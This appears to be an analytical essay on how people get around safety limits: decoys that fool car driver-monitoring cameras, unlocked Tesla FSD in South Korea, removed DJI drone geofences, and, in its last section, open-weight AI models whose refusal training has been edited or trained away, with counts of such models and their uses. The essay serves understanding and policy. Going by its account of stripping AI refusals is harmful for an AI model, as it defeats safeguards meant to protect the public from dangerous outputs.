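It is hard to define effective monitoring. In the Chinese draft, the main monitoring tests use at least three adults with no glasses, hats or masks and almost no facial hair. These adults take their hands off the wheel, close their eyes, or do both. The tests are a sensible way to check whether the monitor detects an inattentive person, but a car could pass all of them and still accept a plastic head as a driver, or fail to detect the eyes of a driver in sunglasses.

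Other requirements make deception harder without mentioning it. Under both texts, the system may switch on only if the driver is in the driver's seat with the belt fastened, and it must hand back control or shut down if that changes. Wang's device, which imitated a hand, would not have met the seat requirement. Checking both hands and eyes also helps, because a weight on the wheel can fool only the hand check and a doll head only the eye check. The UN regulation also requires a further check, such as one for drowsiness, when the driver has given no input for a long time.

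Drivers can get around these defences even when they are combined. They can buy two cheap decoys instead of one, and seat and belt checks don't catch a driver who falls asleep in the right seat with the belt on. Training doesn't help much either. Owners in the Netherlands must pass a tutorial and a quiz before they can use FSD, which may correct a misunderstanding of what the system can do, but someone who buys a doll head to fool the camera already understands what the camera is for.

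Outsiders cannot easily judge how regulators apply the misuse clause. The Dutch vehicle authority, for example, approved FSD under UN Regulation 171 in April 2026, after 18 months of assessment and 1.6 million km of driving in Europe, and five other EU countries accepted its certificate. Popa reports that the assessment is confidential at Tesla's request, so outsiders cannot tell whether the authority tested the camera against decoys or accepted a written explanation. The approval came about two months before the reports of doll heads, so the authority could reasonably ask Tesla for new evidence.

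Resistance to decoys may soon matter more. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a 02 series of amendments* (2026) describes an amendment, proposed in April 2026, that would cover periods when the car does not ask for hands on the wheel, along with stronger monitoring and warnings. During those periods, the system would rely mostly on the camera to check the driver's attention, so fooling the camera could be enough to defeat the check. Regulators could prepare by repeating the existing eyes-closed tests with decoys already on sale.

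## Unlocking self-driving features that a car is not approved to use

Drivers who look away crash more often, so an attention check guards against a known danger. The regional lock on Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is much weaker evidence of danger, because it means only that the authorities have not approved the feature for that car in that country. They may have tested it and found it unsafe, or they may never have examined it.

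A feature can also gain approval without any change to the car. According to Tom's Hardware's *South Korea clamps down on Tesla drivers*, Tesla builds the same computer into every car, whether or not local rules allow the feature. So the feature an owner unlocks may be legal in an identical car in another country.

The lock can still be a safety limit, since approval rules exist partly to keep untested systems off public roads. But the owner doesn't know how much unlocking raises the risk, because that depends on what a proper assessment would have found.

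### Eighty owners in South Korea

In late March 2026 Tesla's Korean subsidiary reported a weakness in its cars' software to the transport ministry as a cybersecurity threat. Owners abroad were already using unofficial devices to switch on FSD. Digital Today reported that on 31 March the ministry called the practice clearly illegal and urged Korean owners not to try it. On 23 April the ministry announced that it had asked the police to investigate, according to Asia Business Daily's *Tesla's Unauthorized Full Self-Driving Activation Prompts Investigation Request*.

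Six months later, on 27 October, Seoul police announced that they had referred 80 Tesla owners to prosecutors and seized 21 devices. According to *테슬라 ‘FSD’ 비인가 장치에 불법 제작까지…80명 무더기 송치* (2026), a report in the Seoul daily 서울신문, the suspected offence falls under the Motor Vehicle Management Act. The act forbids unauthorised changes to software that could affect a car's safety, so prosecutors don't need to show that anyone was hurt. The maximum penalty is two years in prison or a fine of 20 million won (about $15,000).

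Some owners bought their devices from sellers in Europe and China, and others made their own. IT之家's *80名特斯拉韩国车主因非法破解激活FSD而被移送检方，查扣21台设备* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on two Korean news agencies, describes a suspect with an IT job who combined publicly available code with technical information about the car's electronics. Police also found that some suspects had swapped advice online about keeping the activation out of the car's records, so those owners, at least, probably knew they were breaking a rule.

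Some English-language reports, including Kenney's *80 Tesla Owners Arrested For Allegedly 'Jailbreaking' Full Self-Driving Mode* (2026), wrongly said that the owners were arrested. The likely source of the error is the Korean word 검거 (*geomgeo*), which appears in *테슬라 'FSD', 인증 없이 켰다…80명 무더기 '적발'* (2026), from the Korean business newspaper 이데일리. Dictionaries often translate it as "arrest", but Korean police also use it when they catch a suspect without holding them in custody. Schock's *Schwarzfahrer 🚗 Tesla-Fahrer knacken Full-Self-Driving-Sperre* (2026) states that police referred all 80 to prosecutors without arresting them. They were still only suspects at that point, and prosecutors had yet to decide what to do.

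The number of Korean owners who unlocked FSD is unknown. The Investor's *Only 2.4% of vehicles eligible, as 85 illegal activation attempts recorded* reports that the authorities had recorded 85 attempts by 28 April. That is close to 80, so the police may mostly have worked through cases the ministry had passed to them. Privacy law restricts officials' access to data from individual cars, which makes new cases hard to find.

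### Approval by factory

Whether a Tesla in South Korea may use FSD depends mainly on where Tesla built it. Under the country's free trade agreement with the United States, a car that meets American safety standards counts as meeting Korean ones. Cars from Tesla's Shanghai factory, which make up more than 90% of its sales in the country, have to meet the Korean standards separately.

In April 2026 the eligible cars were the American-built Model S, Model X and Cybertruck, which made up 4,292 (2.4%) of the 180,684 Teslas registered in South Korea. In July Tesla extended a slimmed-down version of FSD to older American-built Model 3 and Model Y cars, as Bizhankook's *Tesla FSD V14 Lite Launched in Korea… Is My Car Eligible?* explains. Several reports on the October case mistakenly listed only the three original models. The Model Ys that Tesla has supplied to South Korea from Shanghai since 2023,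 and the Model 3s it has supplied from there since 2024, remain excluded.

Since the July release, an American-built Model 3 from 2019 can legally use a version of FSD on an older, slower computer, while a new Model 3 from Shanghai can't use FSD at all. If the rule were based on how well each car can drive itself, one would expect the reverse.

The approval of American-built cars also does not show that Korean officials tested FSD rigorously. US carmakers certify their own compliance with federal standards, and no US agency has to approve a driver assistance system before it goes on sale. The Korea Times (2025) reported that Tesla had received a Level 2 certification for the Korean launch, but that experts saw a lack of institutional safeguards. The lock on Shanghai-built cars is therefore poor evidence that they are more dangerous than the approved ones.

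### What the owners paid for

Some owners had bought FSD years earlier and never been able to use it. Electrek's *Tesla cracks down on FSD hacking devices, remotely shuts down access* reports that some buyers of Shanghai-built cars in South Korea paid more than $6,000 for it. Asia Business Daily's *Government Regulation Is the Issue* reports that other Korean owners have sued Tesla for refunds of FSD, which remained unusable in the country for nine years. At a hearing in March 2026, Tesla blamed government regulation and argued that it had never promised a date.

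European owners had a similar complaint, because Tesla had repeatedly missed its expected dates for approval there. By the end of September, Germany had still not accepted the Dutch approval of April 2026, according to Schock. An EU-wide vote was due in December at the earliest.

Other owners were probably trying to avoid the price. Kim Pil-su, a professor of automotive engineering, told The Investor that an American-built Tesla costs roughly 20 million won more than a Chinese-built one, and that FSD costs another 8 to 9 million won. The unlocking devices sold for around €500 (about 750,000 won), less than a tenth of the price of FSD alone. An owner who used one instead of buying FSD can't complain of having been cheated.

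Owners who paid for the feature have a legitimate grievance against Tesla, which a refund would settle without affecting anyone else. Unlocking the feature exposes pedestrians and other drivers, who had no part in the sale, to whatever risk it carries. The owners' case for unlocking it therefore depends less on what they paid than on whether the unlocked cars are more dangerous.

Drivers who could afford to change cars could also get the feature legally by buying an eligible one. After the July release, completed sales of eligible used Teslas on one Korean trading platform rose to 3.2 times their earlier level, according to Money Today's *With FSD unlocked, used Teslas become 'precious'* (2026). Prices of older American-built Model Ys rose by only 2%.

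### How an unlocked car could be more dangerous

Korean police warned that FSD activated without authorisation might misread traffic conditions or do something the driver didn't intend. Driving software can fail this way at signs, lane markings and junctions that its developers did not prepare it for. The warning is strong where Tesla has not yet released the feature at all, as in most of Europe before the Dutch approval.

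The concern about local signs is weaker in South Korea, where Tesla already offers FSD on the same roads. If a Shanghai-built car runs the same release as an approved car with the same cameras and computer, it should handle those signs equally well. If the device instead activates software that Tesla prepared for another country, the police are right to worry. They have not publicly explained which of these happened, though this is the most important question in the case.

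The unlocking device adds its own risk. Observers guess from a photograph released by police that it connects to the network linking the car's electronic parts. Tesla called such devices a cybersecurity threat that attackers might exploit. The company has an interest in emphasising this, but the concern is reasonable because nobody has tested how a homemade part on that network behaves when it fails. An owner who avoids software updates to keep the feature would also miss safety fixes.

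Tesla warned owners that they would be "100% liable" for any accident while using an unlocking device, and that it might refuse warranty repairs even if the device had not caused the damage. Schock warns German readers that tampering with a car's electronics can cause problems with its road approval and insurance. Tesla's statement doesn't bind a court, but an insurer might well dispute a claim. An injured pedestrian could then wait longer for compensation.

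No crash has come to light. Schock attributes this to the police in one place and to Electrek in another, so it isn't clear that the police confirmed it. The absence of known crashes is also weak evidence of safety. If all 80 owners had used FSD for six months, that would be 40 car-years. By the same arithmetic as for the insulin trials, zero crashes in that time would be compatible with a true rate as high as one crash per car every 13 years. The owners also had good reason to keep quiet about a minor collision.

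The safety of FSD is disputed even where it is legal. In October 2025 the US regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), which covers about 2.88 million cars and includes reports of cars running red lights. The investigation is a better reason to examine approved cars more closely than to unlock FSD in unapproved ones, though owners could take it as proof that approval means little.

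Tesla could probably answer much of the question by comparing how often drivers had to take over from FSD in unlocked cars and in approved ones on the same Korean roads, since it can identify unlocked cars from their logs. If the rates were similar, the lock on Shanghai-built cars would seem to result from trade law rather than a difference in safety.

### Tesla's remote shutdowns

Tesla acted against the devices without waiting for the police. By April 2026, owners in Europe, South Korea, China and Turkey were reporting that the company had remotely contacted their cars, detected a device and removed FSD, leaving them with basic Autopilot. In China, Tesla told some owners, including people who had paid for FSD, that it had permanently banned them from using it. In South Korea, it also issued software updates to block the devices, but industry officials told The Investor that these had limited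 effect.

Switching off an unapproved feature is easy to defend because it protects other road users quickly and, unlike prosecution, doesn't give the owner a criminal record. The permanent ban is harder to justify, because an owner who paid for FSD loses it even if regulators later approve it for their car. Owners who never paid lose nothing they were entitled to. A ban that ended on approval would protect the public just as well until then, though it might deter fewer people.

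Electrek accepts that Tesla was entitled to disable the devices, but objects that the company can search a car and withdraw a paid feature without the owner's consent. It also accuses Tesla of a double standard, because Elon Musk had shared videos by a prominent Tesla promoter who, according to Electrek, was evidently using a device to suppress the car's attention warnings. Electrek considers that arguably more dangerous than unlocking FSD in a country where it isn't approved. The difference between doing something known to be dangerous and using a feature that hasn't been approved supports that view.

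Park Yong-gap, the South Korean member of parliament who released the April figures, argues that investigations and remote blocking only react to each new method, and has called for changes to the law. Approving the Shanghai-built cars for FSD, if they pass an assessment, would remove most of the motive to unlock it for owners who have already paid for it. It would do little to deter those who want FSD for only the price of a device.

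### openpilot and its altered versions

The Korean owners used the manufacturer's own software in cars where it wasn't allowed. openpilot, publicly available driver assistance software from the American company comma.ai, instead takes over steering and, in many models, speed control from the carmaker's system. It runs on a separate device behind the windscreen. Like FSD, it is a Level 2 system, and a camera checks that the driver is watching the road.

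The company's founder, George Hotz, first planned to sell a finished product, the comma one, for $999. On 27 October 2016 NHTSA sent the company a legal order to explain how the device worked, which cars and road conditions it was meant for, how owners would install it, and what testing showed it was safe. The agency set a deadline of 10 November, with fines of up to $21,000 a day for failing to answer, and urged the company not to sell the device until it could ensure the device's safety.

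comma.ai had maintained that the driver would remain responsible. NHTSA replied that this was not enough, because some drivers would probably rely on the product for more than it was designed to do. Carmakers' own Level 2 systems face the same objection, so the agency was not holding a small company to a peculiar standard.

Hotz responded to NHTSA's questions by cancelling the comma one the next day, saying he would rather build technology than deal with regulators and lawyers. About a month later he released the software, openpilot, free of charge, without the review the agency had wanted. The company now sells the hardware, and buyers install openpilot themselves. The outcome was not obviously bad for safety. In 2020 Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, scored openpilot above every carmaker's system in its comparison, partly because it was good at keeping drivers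 attentive.

That result applies only to the version comma.ai publishes. Anyone can alter the code, and some people distribute modified versions. Under its safety rules, comma.ai prohibits these developers from disabling or weakening the driver monitoring, and it bans those who do, along with their users, from its servers. It otherwise allows a great deal of modification, so its strictest rule protects against a known danger, whereas Tesla issues bans for using a feature without approval.

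The penalty is much milder than Tesla's, however. A banned user loses comma.ai's online services, but the altered software still drives the car. The ban may deter a hobbyist who values those services, but it is unlikely to deter someone who chose the altered version so they could stop watching the road.

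## Removing no-fly zones and height limits from drones

The lock on Tesla's self-driving feature was based on South Korean law, but no law required the boundaries that DJI programmed into its drones. According to DJI (2025), the company introduced geofencing voluntarily in 2013, when consumer drones were new and there were few formal rules for flying them. DJI also decided where to set the boundaries, so they could stop a drone from starting where its owner could legally fly and leave open places where flying was illegal.

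### How the zones and the height cap worked

Hunterbrook's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* describes DJI's strictest no-fly zones, which covered places such as airports, military bases and nuclear plants. A DJI drone would not take off inside one. If it reached the edge of a zone in flight, it slowed down and hovered. If it got inside anyway, it landed automatically, and the pilot could move it sideways but not make it climb.

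The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* on a 2017 collision lists four types of DJI flight zone, ranging from simple warnings to outright blocks. Temporary restrictions, such as those over a wildfire or a presidential visit, usually fell into a middle category that an owner with a verified DJI account could unlock. The app could apply a new temporary restriction only if the pilot's phone or tablet had been online while the restriction was active.

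According to IBTimes UK, DJI limited its Mavic drone to 500 metres above its takeoff point. US rules generally set a ceiling of 400 feet (about 120 metres) above the ground, so an owner on flat land could fly at four times the legal height without altering the drone.

Many pilots flew too high. For the FAA-funded study *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis*, Wallace, Rice and colleagues (2025) used receivers near US airports to pick up the signals that drones broadcast. They found that 22.4% of drone activity took place above 400 feet. Some of it was probably legal, because the rules allow higher flights near tall structures.

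In mountains the cap could be too strict instead. A drone following a steep slope can be 500 metres above its starting point but only 50 metres from the ground.

### The 2017 dispute

In 2017 a Russian company was openly selling hardware and software that removed DJI's limits, for $200 to $550. In *Russian Drone Mod Jailbreaks DJI Safety Feature* (Reagan, 2017), a spokesperson defended the business by saying that owners with all their official documents still waited too long for DJI's approval, and that DJI's limits were tighter than local law in many countries. The company also claimed to receive many requests from firefighters, emergency services and police.

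A seller has reason to mention its most respectable customers, and nobody outside the company could check the claim. But DJI later acknowledged such delays, so the complaint was probably genuine. DJI's acknowledgement doesn't show what share of buyers had such a good reason.

The seller's advertising suggests that many didn't. It showed one customer's drone climbing past 2,000 feet and another at about 5,600 feet over Moscow. Curiosity and showing off explain those flights better than emergency work does. The modifications also raised speed limits, allowed other makers' batteries and removed a check that kept the drone from starting with a very cold battery, so some buyers may never have cared about no-fly zones.

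Professional users had a commercial reason to remove the limits. DJI has conceded that its manual reviews could cause commercial operators to lose work. For example, a film crew with official approval to fly for one morning can't use a licence that arrives that afternoon. Combatants have used consumer drones for reconnaissance and bombing, so they also have a reason to remove any no-fly zone a manufacturer sets over a war zone.

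The seller's argument is weak because its product did far more than even the customers with the best reasons for using it needed. It even let drones fly directly over a runway, which DJI's own override would not allow.

DJI replied that its safety systems were "advisory" and that disabling one might accidentally disable others and make the drone behave unpredictably. It also refused warranty repairs for damage caused by tampering. The warning about side effects was reasonable, because neither the seller nor its customers could test a modified drone as thoroughly as DJI had tested the original.

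### Updates and authorised overrides

DJI could change its limits after sale by updating the firmware, the software that runs the drone. An update can close a loophole that a modification depends on. The Russian seller offered to restore older firmware, so some customers evidently wanted to undo DJI's changes.

Updates also improved the map. *Study finds drones flying into danger*, from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), reports that DJI reshaped its airport zones to protect runway approaches and advised customers to update. Researchers at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University suggested also building in the FAA's height limits for each square of airspace near an airport. A more accurate map would have removed one legitimate reason to tamper with the limits.

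DJI let owners unlock a restricted area for up to three days. They could do this in advance on DJI's website or on the spot with an internet connection.

In August 2017 this override began to fail intermittently for some temporary restrictions. Authorised users were trying to fly firefighting and disaster recovery missions, so after many complaints DJI switched off temporary restrictions in its system for everyone while it looked for the fault. It did not tell users. The restrictions came back in October.

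DJI's choice was defensible if we consider only the pilots who knew the rules, because they could check official notices themselves and the block was interfering with urgent work. But other pilots had come to rely on the app to tell them where they could fly, and to them the absence of a block now looked like permission.

### DJI withdraws its no-fly zones

On 13 January 2025, DJI began replacing its restricted zones in the United States with warnings that a pilot can dismiss. It explained that regulators put final responsibility on the operator. Adam Welsh, its head of global policy, said in NBC 7 San Diego's *Drone company's software will no longer stop flights over wildfires* that regulators had had about 12 years to make geofencing compulsory and none had. He also argued that anyone with bad intentions would have disabled it anyway.

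Some critics thought the timing looked political because Congress had been considering a ban on new DJI drones. DJI denied any connection and said it had planned the US change months earlier. It had already made the same change in Britain and several EU countries, starting in January 2024. It reported "no evidence of increased risk" there but gave no supporting figures.

Welsh was right that a geofence does little to stop a determined offender, but its main value was in stopping people who would never think of altering a drone. *Busy airspace*, a US Forest Service article (Avitt, 2026), sorts the pilots who fly over wildfires into "criminal, careless or clueless". A geofence can stop the careless and clueless pilots even if every criminal gets round it.

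The Embry-Riddle researchers had also found, according to AVweb, that geofencing did little to deter pilots unless it restricted the flight. Warnings that a pilot could easily override, the kind that make up DJI's new system, had little effect.

DJI could have addressed its two main complaints while keeping the block. It could have loaded the FAA's map into the old system and, in principle, accepted the FAA's instant approvals as proof of permission. Instead, it adopted the FAA's map only when it stopped enforcing the boundaries. Ending enforcement took less work and also relieved DJI of deciding who could fly where, a job no regulator had asked it to do.

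In November 2025 DJI extended the change to its remaining markets and said it would close its unlocking service in early 2026. An owner with official permission no longer has a reason to remove DJI's no-fly zones.

### Drone sightings before and after

If the old zones had been preventing many flights, reports of drones near US airports should have risen after January 2025. DJI is large enough for a change in its software to affect the number of reports. Unmanned Airspace's *DJI drones account for more than 96% of US operations* takes that figure from a study of drones detected in 2025.

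Drone sightings show no lasting rise after DJI's change. Airspace Watch's *Q3 2025 UAS Trends* (2025) counts 411 in the first quarter of 2025, about 25.6% more than a year earlier, which implies roughly 327 in the first quarter of 2024. Magill's *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* (2026) reports 320 for the first quarter of 2026, so the 2025 increase doesn't look like an effect of DJI's change. Owners had to accept an update before the blocks disappeared, so more of them should have been flying without blocks in 2026 than in early 2025.

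The FAA's fourth-quarter counts show the same pattern, with 382 sightings in 2019 and 304 in 2025. The doubling in Magill's title is a seasonal effect. Sightings rose from 320 in winter to 601 in spring, but there were 617 the previous spring.

The rate of sightings is hard to calculate because the number of drones in use is uncertain. As of November 2025 the FAA had registered about 454,000 commercial drones and 371,000 recreational flyers, who may own several drones each. The FAA had forecast a commercial fleet of more than one million by the end of that year, according to GAO, Congress's auditor. Approvals to fly near airports grew by 9.2% between 2024 and 2025. If flying grew at a similar pace, sightings per flight probably fell.

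However, sightings are a poor measure of what the geofence did. Many may not involve drones. In June 2026 an airline pilot reported hitting a drone at about 3,000 feet on approach to New York's JFK airport, but inspectors found no damage. Other reports in the FAA's data describe drones at 4,000 feet or more. An unaltered DJI drone with a 500-metre cap could not climb that far above its take-off point, so these reports, if correct, would suggest a different make or a removed height limit. The strictest zones were also close to airports and other sensitive sites, so removing them would hardly affect what pilots see several miles out.

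The figures are good evidence against a large surge near airports, but they can't rule out more flights over prisons, power plants or the ends of runways. Wallace and colleagues, whose data came from before the change, predicted more incursions of this kind. Researchers could test the prediction by using the same receivers to count flights inside the former restricted zones and comparing the trend with nearby areas that DJI never blocked.

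The share of crop-spraying operators who reported at least one unsafe drone encounter rose more steadily, from 11% in 2023 to 16% in 2024 and 20% in 2025, according to AVweb's *Ag Aircraft Drone Encounters Increased In 2025 Season* (2026). The rise began before DJI's US change and did not speed up afterwards. Farmland is also mostly outside no-fly zones, so growth in drone use is a more likely cause.

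Most known drone incursions over wildfires happened while the old zones were still in force. US agencies recorded 125 from 2018 to 2024. Another 168 occurred in a few days in January 2025 over the Palisades and Eaton fires near Los Angeles, before DJI's change. Avitt's figures for all of 2025 are 218 sightings nationally, including 184 at those two fires. The other 34 are nearly double the earlier average of 18 a year, but with such small numbers, a bad fire season or better detection could account for the difference.

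### The Los Angeles collision and two others

On 9 January 2025, a DJI drone hit a Canadian firefighting plane over the Palisades fire and left a hole of about three by six inches in its wing. The plane landed safely but was out of service for four days, and all other firefighting flights stopped for 30 minutes. Hunterbrook cited the crash as an example of the danger of flying drones without geofences.

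The crash is a bad example, because it happened four days before DJI withdrew its zones. There is also no sign that the pilot, Peter Akemann, had removed the limit himself. The Justice Department's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (2025) describes how he launched from the top of a car park in Santa Monica, flew at least 2,500 metres towards the fire and lost sight of the drone, but it does not mention any alteration. His lawyers said he had relied on the geofence and it had failed. That claim served his defence, but a failure is plausible, since a temporary restriction worked only if the pilot's device had downloaded it.

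Akemann wanted to see whether a friend's house had survived, according to Courthouse News' *LA County man gets two weeks over drone crash* (2025). The judge sentenced him to two weeks in prison and ordered him to pay a $9,500 fine and $147,000 in restitution. The case shows what a careless pilot can do when a safety limit is missing or doesn't work, but it isn't evidence about people who remove limits.

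The collision that the NTSB investigated in 2017 isn't an example of removing limits either, because the drone's operator had altered nothing. A hobbyist flew his drone 2.5 miles from Brooklyn, well out of sight, and it struck a US Army Black Hawk helicopter at about 300 feet. The helicopter landed with minor damage. The hobbyist did not know about the temporary flight restrictions and relied on DJI's app to warn him, but he flew during the weeks when DJI had switched those warnings off. His tablet also had no mobile connection, so he would probably have missed the warning anyway.

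In February 2020, a drone filming an off-road race in California hit a helicopter filming the same race. The NTSB found that the drone pilot had failed to give way and that the organisers had left drone pilots out of their safety meeting. The drone was about 30 feet up in uncontrolled airspace, so neither a no-fly zone nor a height limit would have prevented the collision.

So none of these three collisions can be counted as harm from removing a limit. But investigators could easily miss that a limit had been removed, because they often have little of the drone to examine. After the Black Hawk collision, they recovered one motor and part of an arm, and found the owner only through a serial number. In the California case, the drone's flight logs were unreadable.

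### A modified drone over a military base

One well-documented flight involved a removed limit. In November 2024 Yinpiao Zhou flew a drone over Vandenberg Space Force Base in California for nearly an hour. The Justice Department reported that the drone climbed almost a mile above the ground, about 13 times the usual legal ceiling. Security staff found him in a neighbouring park with the drone inside his jacket.

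Zhou told investigators that he had installed software to bypass the drone's no-fly zones, according to the affidavit cited in KEYT's *Chinese national and lawful permanent resident Yinpiao Zhou arrested* (2024). *Chinese national sentenced following drone flight during restricted launch*, from the US Air Force Office of Special Investigations, says the software overrode the height limits. It may have done both. The Santa Barbara Independent reported that he had downloaded bypass software in 2019 and had already been fined for flying near a government building in Shanghai. About a month before the Vandenberg flight, he had also searched online for the base's drone rules.

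Nobody was hurt, and the drone hit nothing. The harm was the risk to other aircraft and the aerial photographs of a military site that investigators found on the pilot's devices. He was sentenced to four months, which he had already served, and a year of supervised release, according to *Drone pilot who flew over Vandenberg Space Force Base sentenced*.

Zhou fits Welsh's description of someone whom a geofence won't stop. He still had to look for a way around the limit, and this left messages and an admission that helped investigators show the flight was deliberate. A pilot who crossed the same boundary with a DJI drone today would only have to dismiss a warning, but would still need to remove the height cap to climb almost a mile.

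### What the rules require of manufacturers

US rules mostly regulate the pilot. The FAA leaves geofencing optional, and it limits pilots to 400 feet without requiring drones to stop there. It does require manufacturers to include remote identification, or Remote ID, which broadcasts the drone's identity and position like a number plate, and to design it to be hard to tamper with.

The European Union requires more of manufacturers. Its 2019 product rules say most consumer drones above 250 grams must have remote identification and geo-awareness, a function that loads official airspace maps and warns the pilot of likely breaches. It does not have to block the flight. The rules also require a height limit of 120 metres above the take-off point, although pilots of drones in the heavier classes may be able to select another value. As in the United States, remote identification must resist tampering.

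The United Kingdom inherited the EU's product rules when it left, and has applied its own version since January 2026. New drones in the main classes now need remote identification, and most older camera drones will need it from 2028.

All three systems therefore require less than DJI's old no-fly zones provided, and their rules against tampering protect the identification signal rather than a flight boundary. An American owner who removed DJI's geofence probably broke no aviation rule until they flew the drone somewhere illegal. Removing the height limit is more serious in Europe, because the drone needs the limit to qualify for its class, and the class determines where its owner may fly.

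Enforcement in the United States follows the same pattern. The FAA (2026) announced fines of $1,771 to $36,770 for 18 drone operations, and its examples all concerned where or how someone flew. One was a flight in restricted airspace near Mar-a-Lago, Donald Trump's Florida estate, on 13 January 2025, the day DJI's change took effect. The FAA did not identify the make of the drone. A policy adopted in 2026 requires the agency to take legal action when a flight endangers the public or violates airspace restrictions. The maximum fine is $75,000 per violation.

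Punishing pilots after the flight works only if the authorities can find them, and DJI pointed to remote identification as the way to do so. But according to Commercial UAV News' *The report that might explain the delay in Part 108*, only half of US drones complied with remote identification rules as of April 2025, and the signal carries about a mile. The Verge reported that the drone which hit the firefighting plane weighed less than 250 grams and may not have needed to broadcast, so the FBI expected to have to trace its pilot from the wreckage.

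## Open-weight AI models with their refusals removed

A drone with its no-fly zones removed still has to take off from somewhere, so the police have some chance of finding the pilot. DJI could also update the software on drones it had already sold to change their limits. Anyone can run a copy of an open-weight AI model on their own computer without an internet connection, so the developer has no comparable way to find the user or change the copy.

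### How a model learns to refuse

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The developer first sets its parameters, or weights, by training it on a vast amount of text. This gives the model most of its knowledge but doesn't reliably teach it to refuse requests. The developer then trains it further using sample answers that people have written or rated, adjusting the weights to make the preferred answers more likely, including refusals of dangerous requests.

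OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's weights on its own computers, but the user of an open-weight model has a copy of the model's weights. The model's refusals come from these same weights rather than from a separate mechanism, so the user can remove them by training the model further or editing the weights directly. Either method can leave most of the model's abilities intact.

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models and five unaltered ones. On average, the altered models complied with 80.0% of the requests and the unaltered models with 19.2%. Only about 3% of the altered models' answers were errors or nonsense, so the alterations had not broken them.

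A jailbreak is a prompt, such as an invented story, that tricks an unaltered model. A company that hosts its own model can train it to resist a known jailbreak, and users then have to find another. Users don't need a jailbreak for an uncensored model, and nearly all of Sokhansanj's test prompts were plain requests.

### Thousands of altered models

10a Labs made one of the most detailed counts. It searched the main public site for sharing AI models with 55 keywords, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything published by 15 prolific accounts. This produced 17,727 candidates, which OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted, rejecting about 30% as irrelevant. The rest included 3,471 original uncensored models, published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies, which store the weights less precisely so that the models fit on ordinary computers.

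For the first 22 months, people published about 89 originals a month. The work required specialist knowledge until late 2025, when a publicly available tool automated it. Over the next four and a half months, the average rose to about 338 a month. The number of accounts that had published an original grew from roughly 640 to 1,055.

The tool probably doesn't explain the whole increase. 10a Labs attributes a little over half of the new originals to it, which leaves about 150 a month from other or unidentified methods, still well above the earlier average of 89. Some of those may have come from the tool, since about a fifth of all originals showed no sign of how they were made. But the earlier average covers nearly two years, so it may hide growth that was already under way.

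Two earlier studies used different definitions of an uncensored model. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a program to infer whether a model was uncensored, based on its description, the models it was derived from and its training data. Sokhansanj searched for keywords.

| Study | Data up to | Models counted | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | 11,598 | Models without effective safeguards, about 75% of them compressed copies |
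| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | Models labelled with words such as "uncensored" or "roleplay" |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 11,635 | 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies |

These totals don't show a trend. The count by Lin and colleagues includes models that never had refusal training. The most downloaded model on their list, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had nearly 20 million downloads, but its developer released it without safeguards, so it had none to remove. Sokhansanj's keywords may also have matched role-play models that still refuse dangerous requests.

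The number of models altered with one particular technique is a better sign of growth. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that the main model-sharing site listed more than 6,000 such models, up from about 600 in 2024.

Use is harder to measure, because one person can download a model many times and the site doesn't record copies that people pass on privately. Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads for all 8,608 models together, only slightly more than the 38.4 million for a single popular unaltered model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Despite their number, uncensored models appear to account for a small share of open-weight model use.

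### Why deleting an original leaves its copies

A compressed copy is a complete model that works without the original. Someone else usually publishes it, since only 24% of the accounts that published originals also published compressed copies.

10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed copies of each original. Three accounts had made 52% of the copies, and one of these accounts takes requests from other users. One producer's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies, more than nine each, while the remaining originals averaged about two. Some originals may have had none, and deleting one of those would remove it from public view unless someone had saved it and uploaded it again.

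After 10a Labs had collected its data, one of the three large accounts disappeared from the site, along with its 936 copies. 10a Labs maintains that these models survive as copies elsewhere, but doesn't give a count. Firmer evidence comes from Lin and colleagues, who found that a third of the uncensored models they identified had also spread to five other platforms. Removing those models from one site would therefore have left copies online, as well as copies on private computers, which nobody can count.

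Removing a copy of an uncensored model from a convenient place may still reduce casual use, because application developers mostly seem to choose whatever is easiest to install. One family of uncensored models powers 30% of the applications that 10a Labs found, mainly because a popular program for running models includes it in its standard catalogue. The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began before the automated tool appeared, when models were becoming easier to install.

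### What people build with uncensored models

10a Labs searched a public code-sharing site and narrowed 44,705 candidates to 1,643 programs that used or recommended an uncensored model. About 37% were general chatbots, 16% were cybersecurity tools, and another 16% processed documents.

10a Labs classed 411 of the programs, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, a category that covered hacking, fraud, malware and any content that specifically exploited the lack of refusals. It classed the rest as ambiguous, so even a program that summarises documents counted as potentially harmful if it used an uncensored model.

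The 25% figure depends on a single AI classifier, and no human checked a sample of its decisions. When two security professionals reviewed 229 similar applications for Lin and colleagues, they judged only 14 (6%) malicious and most of the others benign. All 14 were for adult role-play or storytelling.

10a Labs searched later and used application keywords as well as model names, which may have turned up more hacking tools, so the gap between 6% and 25% doesn't necessarily show that developers' intentions got worse. The label "malicious" is also doubtful for sexual fiction about imaginary adults. The human review is a reason to treat 25% as a rough upper estimate for the published programs.

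Neither study shows how often anyone used these programs. Users of the code-sharing site had bookmarked the 1,643 applications about 11,600 times, an average of seven each, and 109 of them accounted for more than a third of the bookmarks. Many of the others may be abandoned experiments. But a criminal with a working tool has good reason not to publish it, so the most harmful uses could be missing from published code.

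### Why users want a model that doesn't refuse

Publishers' descriptions of their models give a rough idea of demand. Of the 11,598 models Lin and colleagues found, publishers advertised 3,446 for adult role-play, 413 for offensive cybersecurity, and 390 for medical advice or anatomy. The descriptions reflect what publishers expected to attract users, which may differ from what users did with the models.

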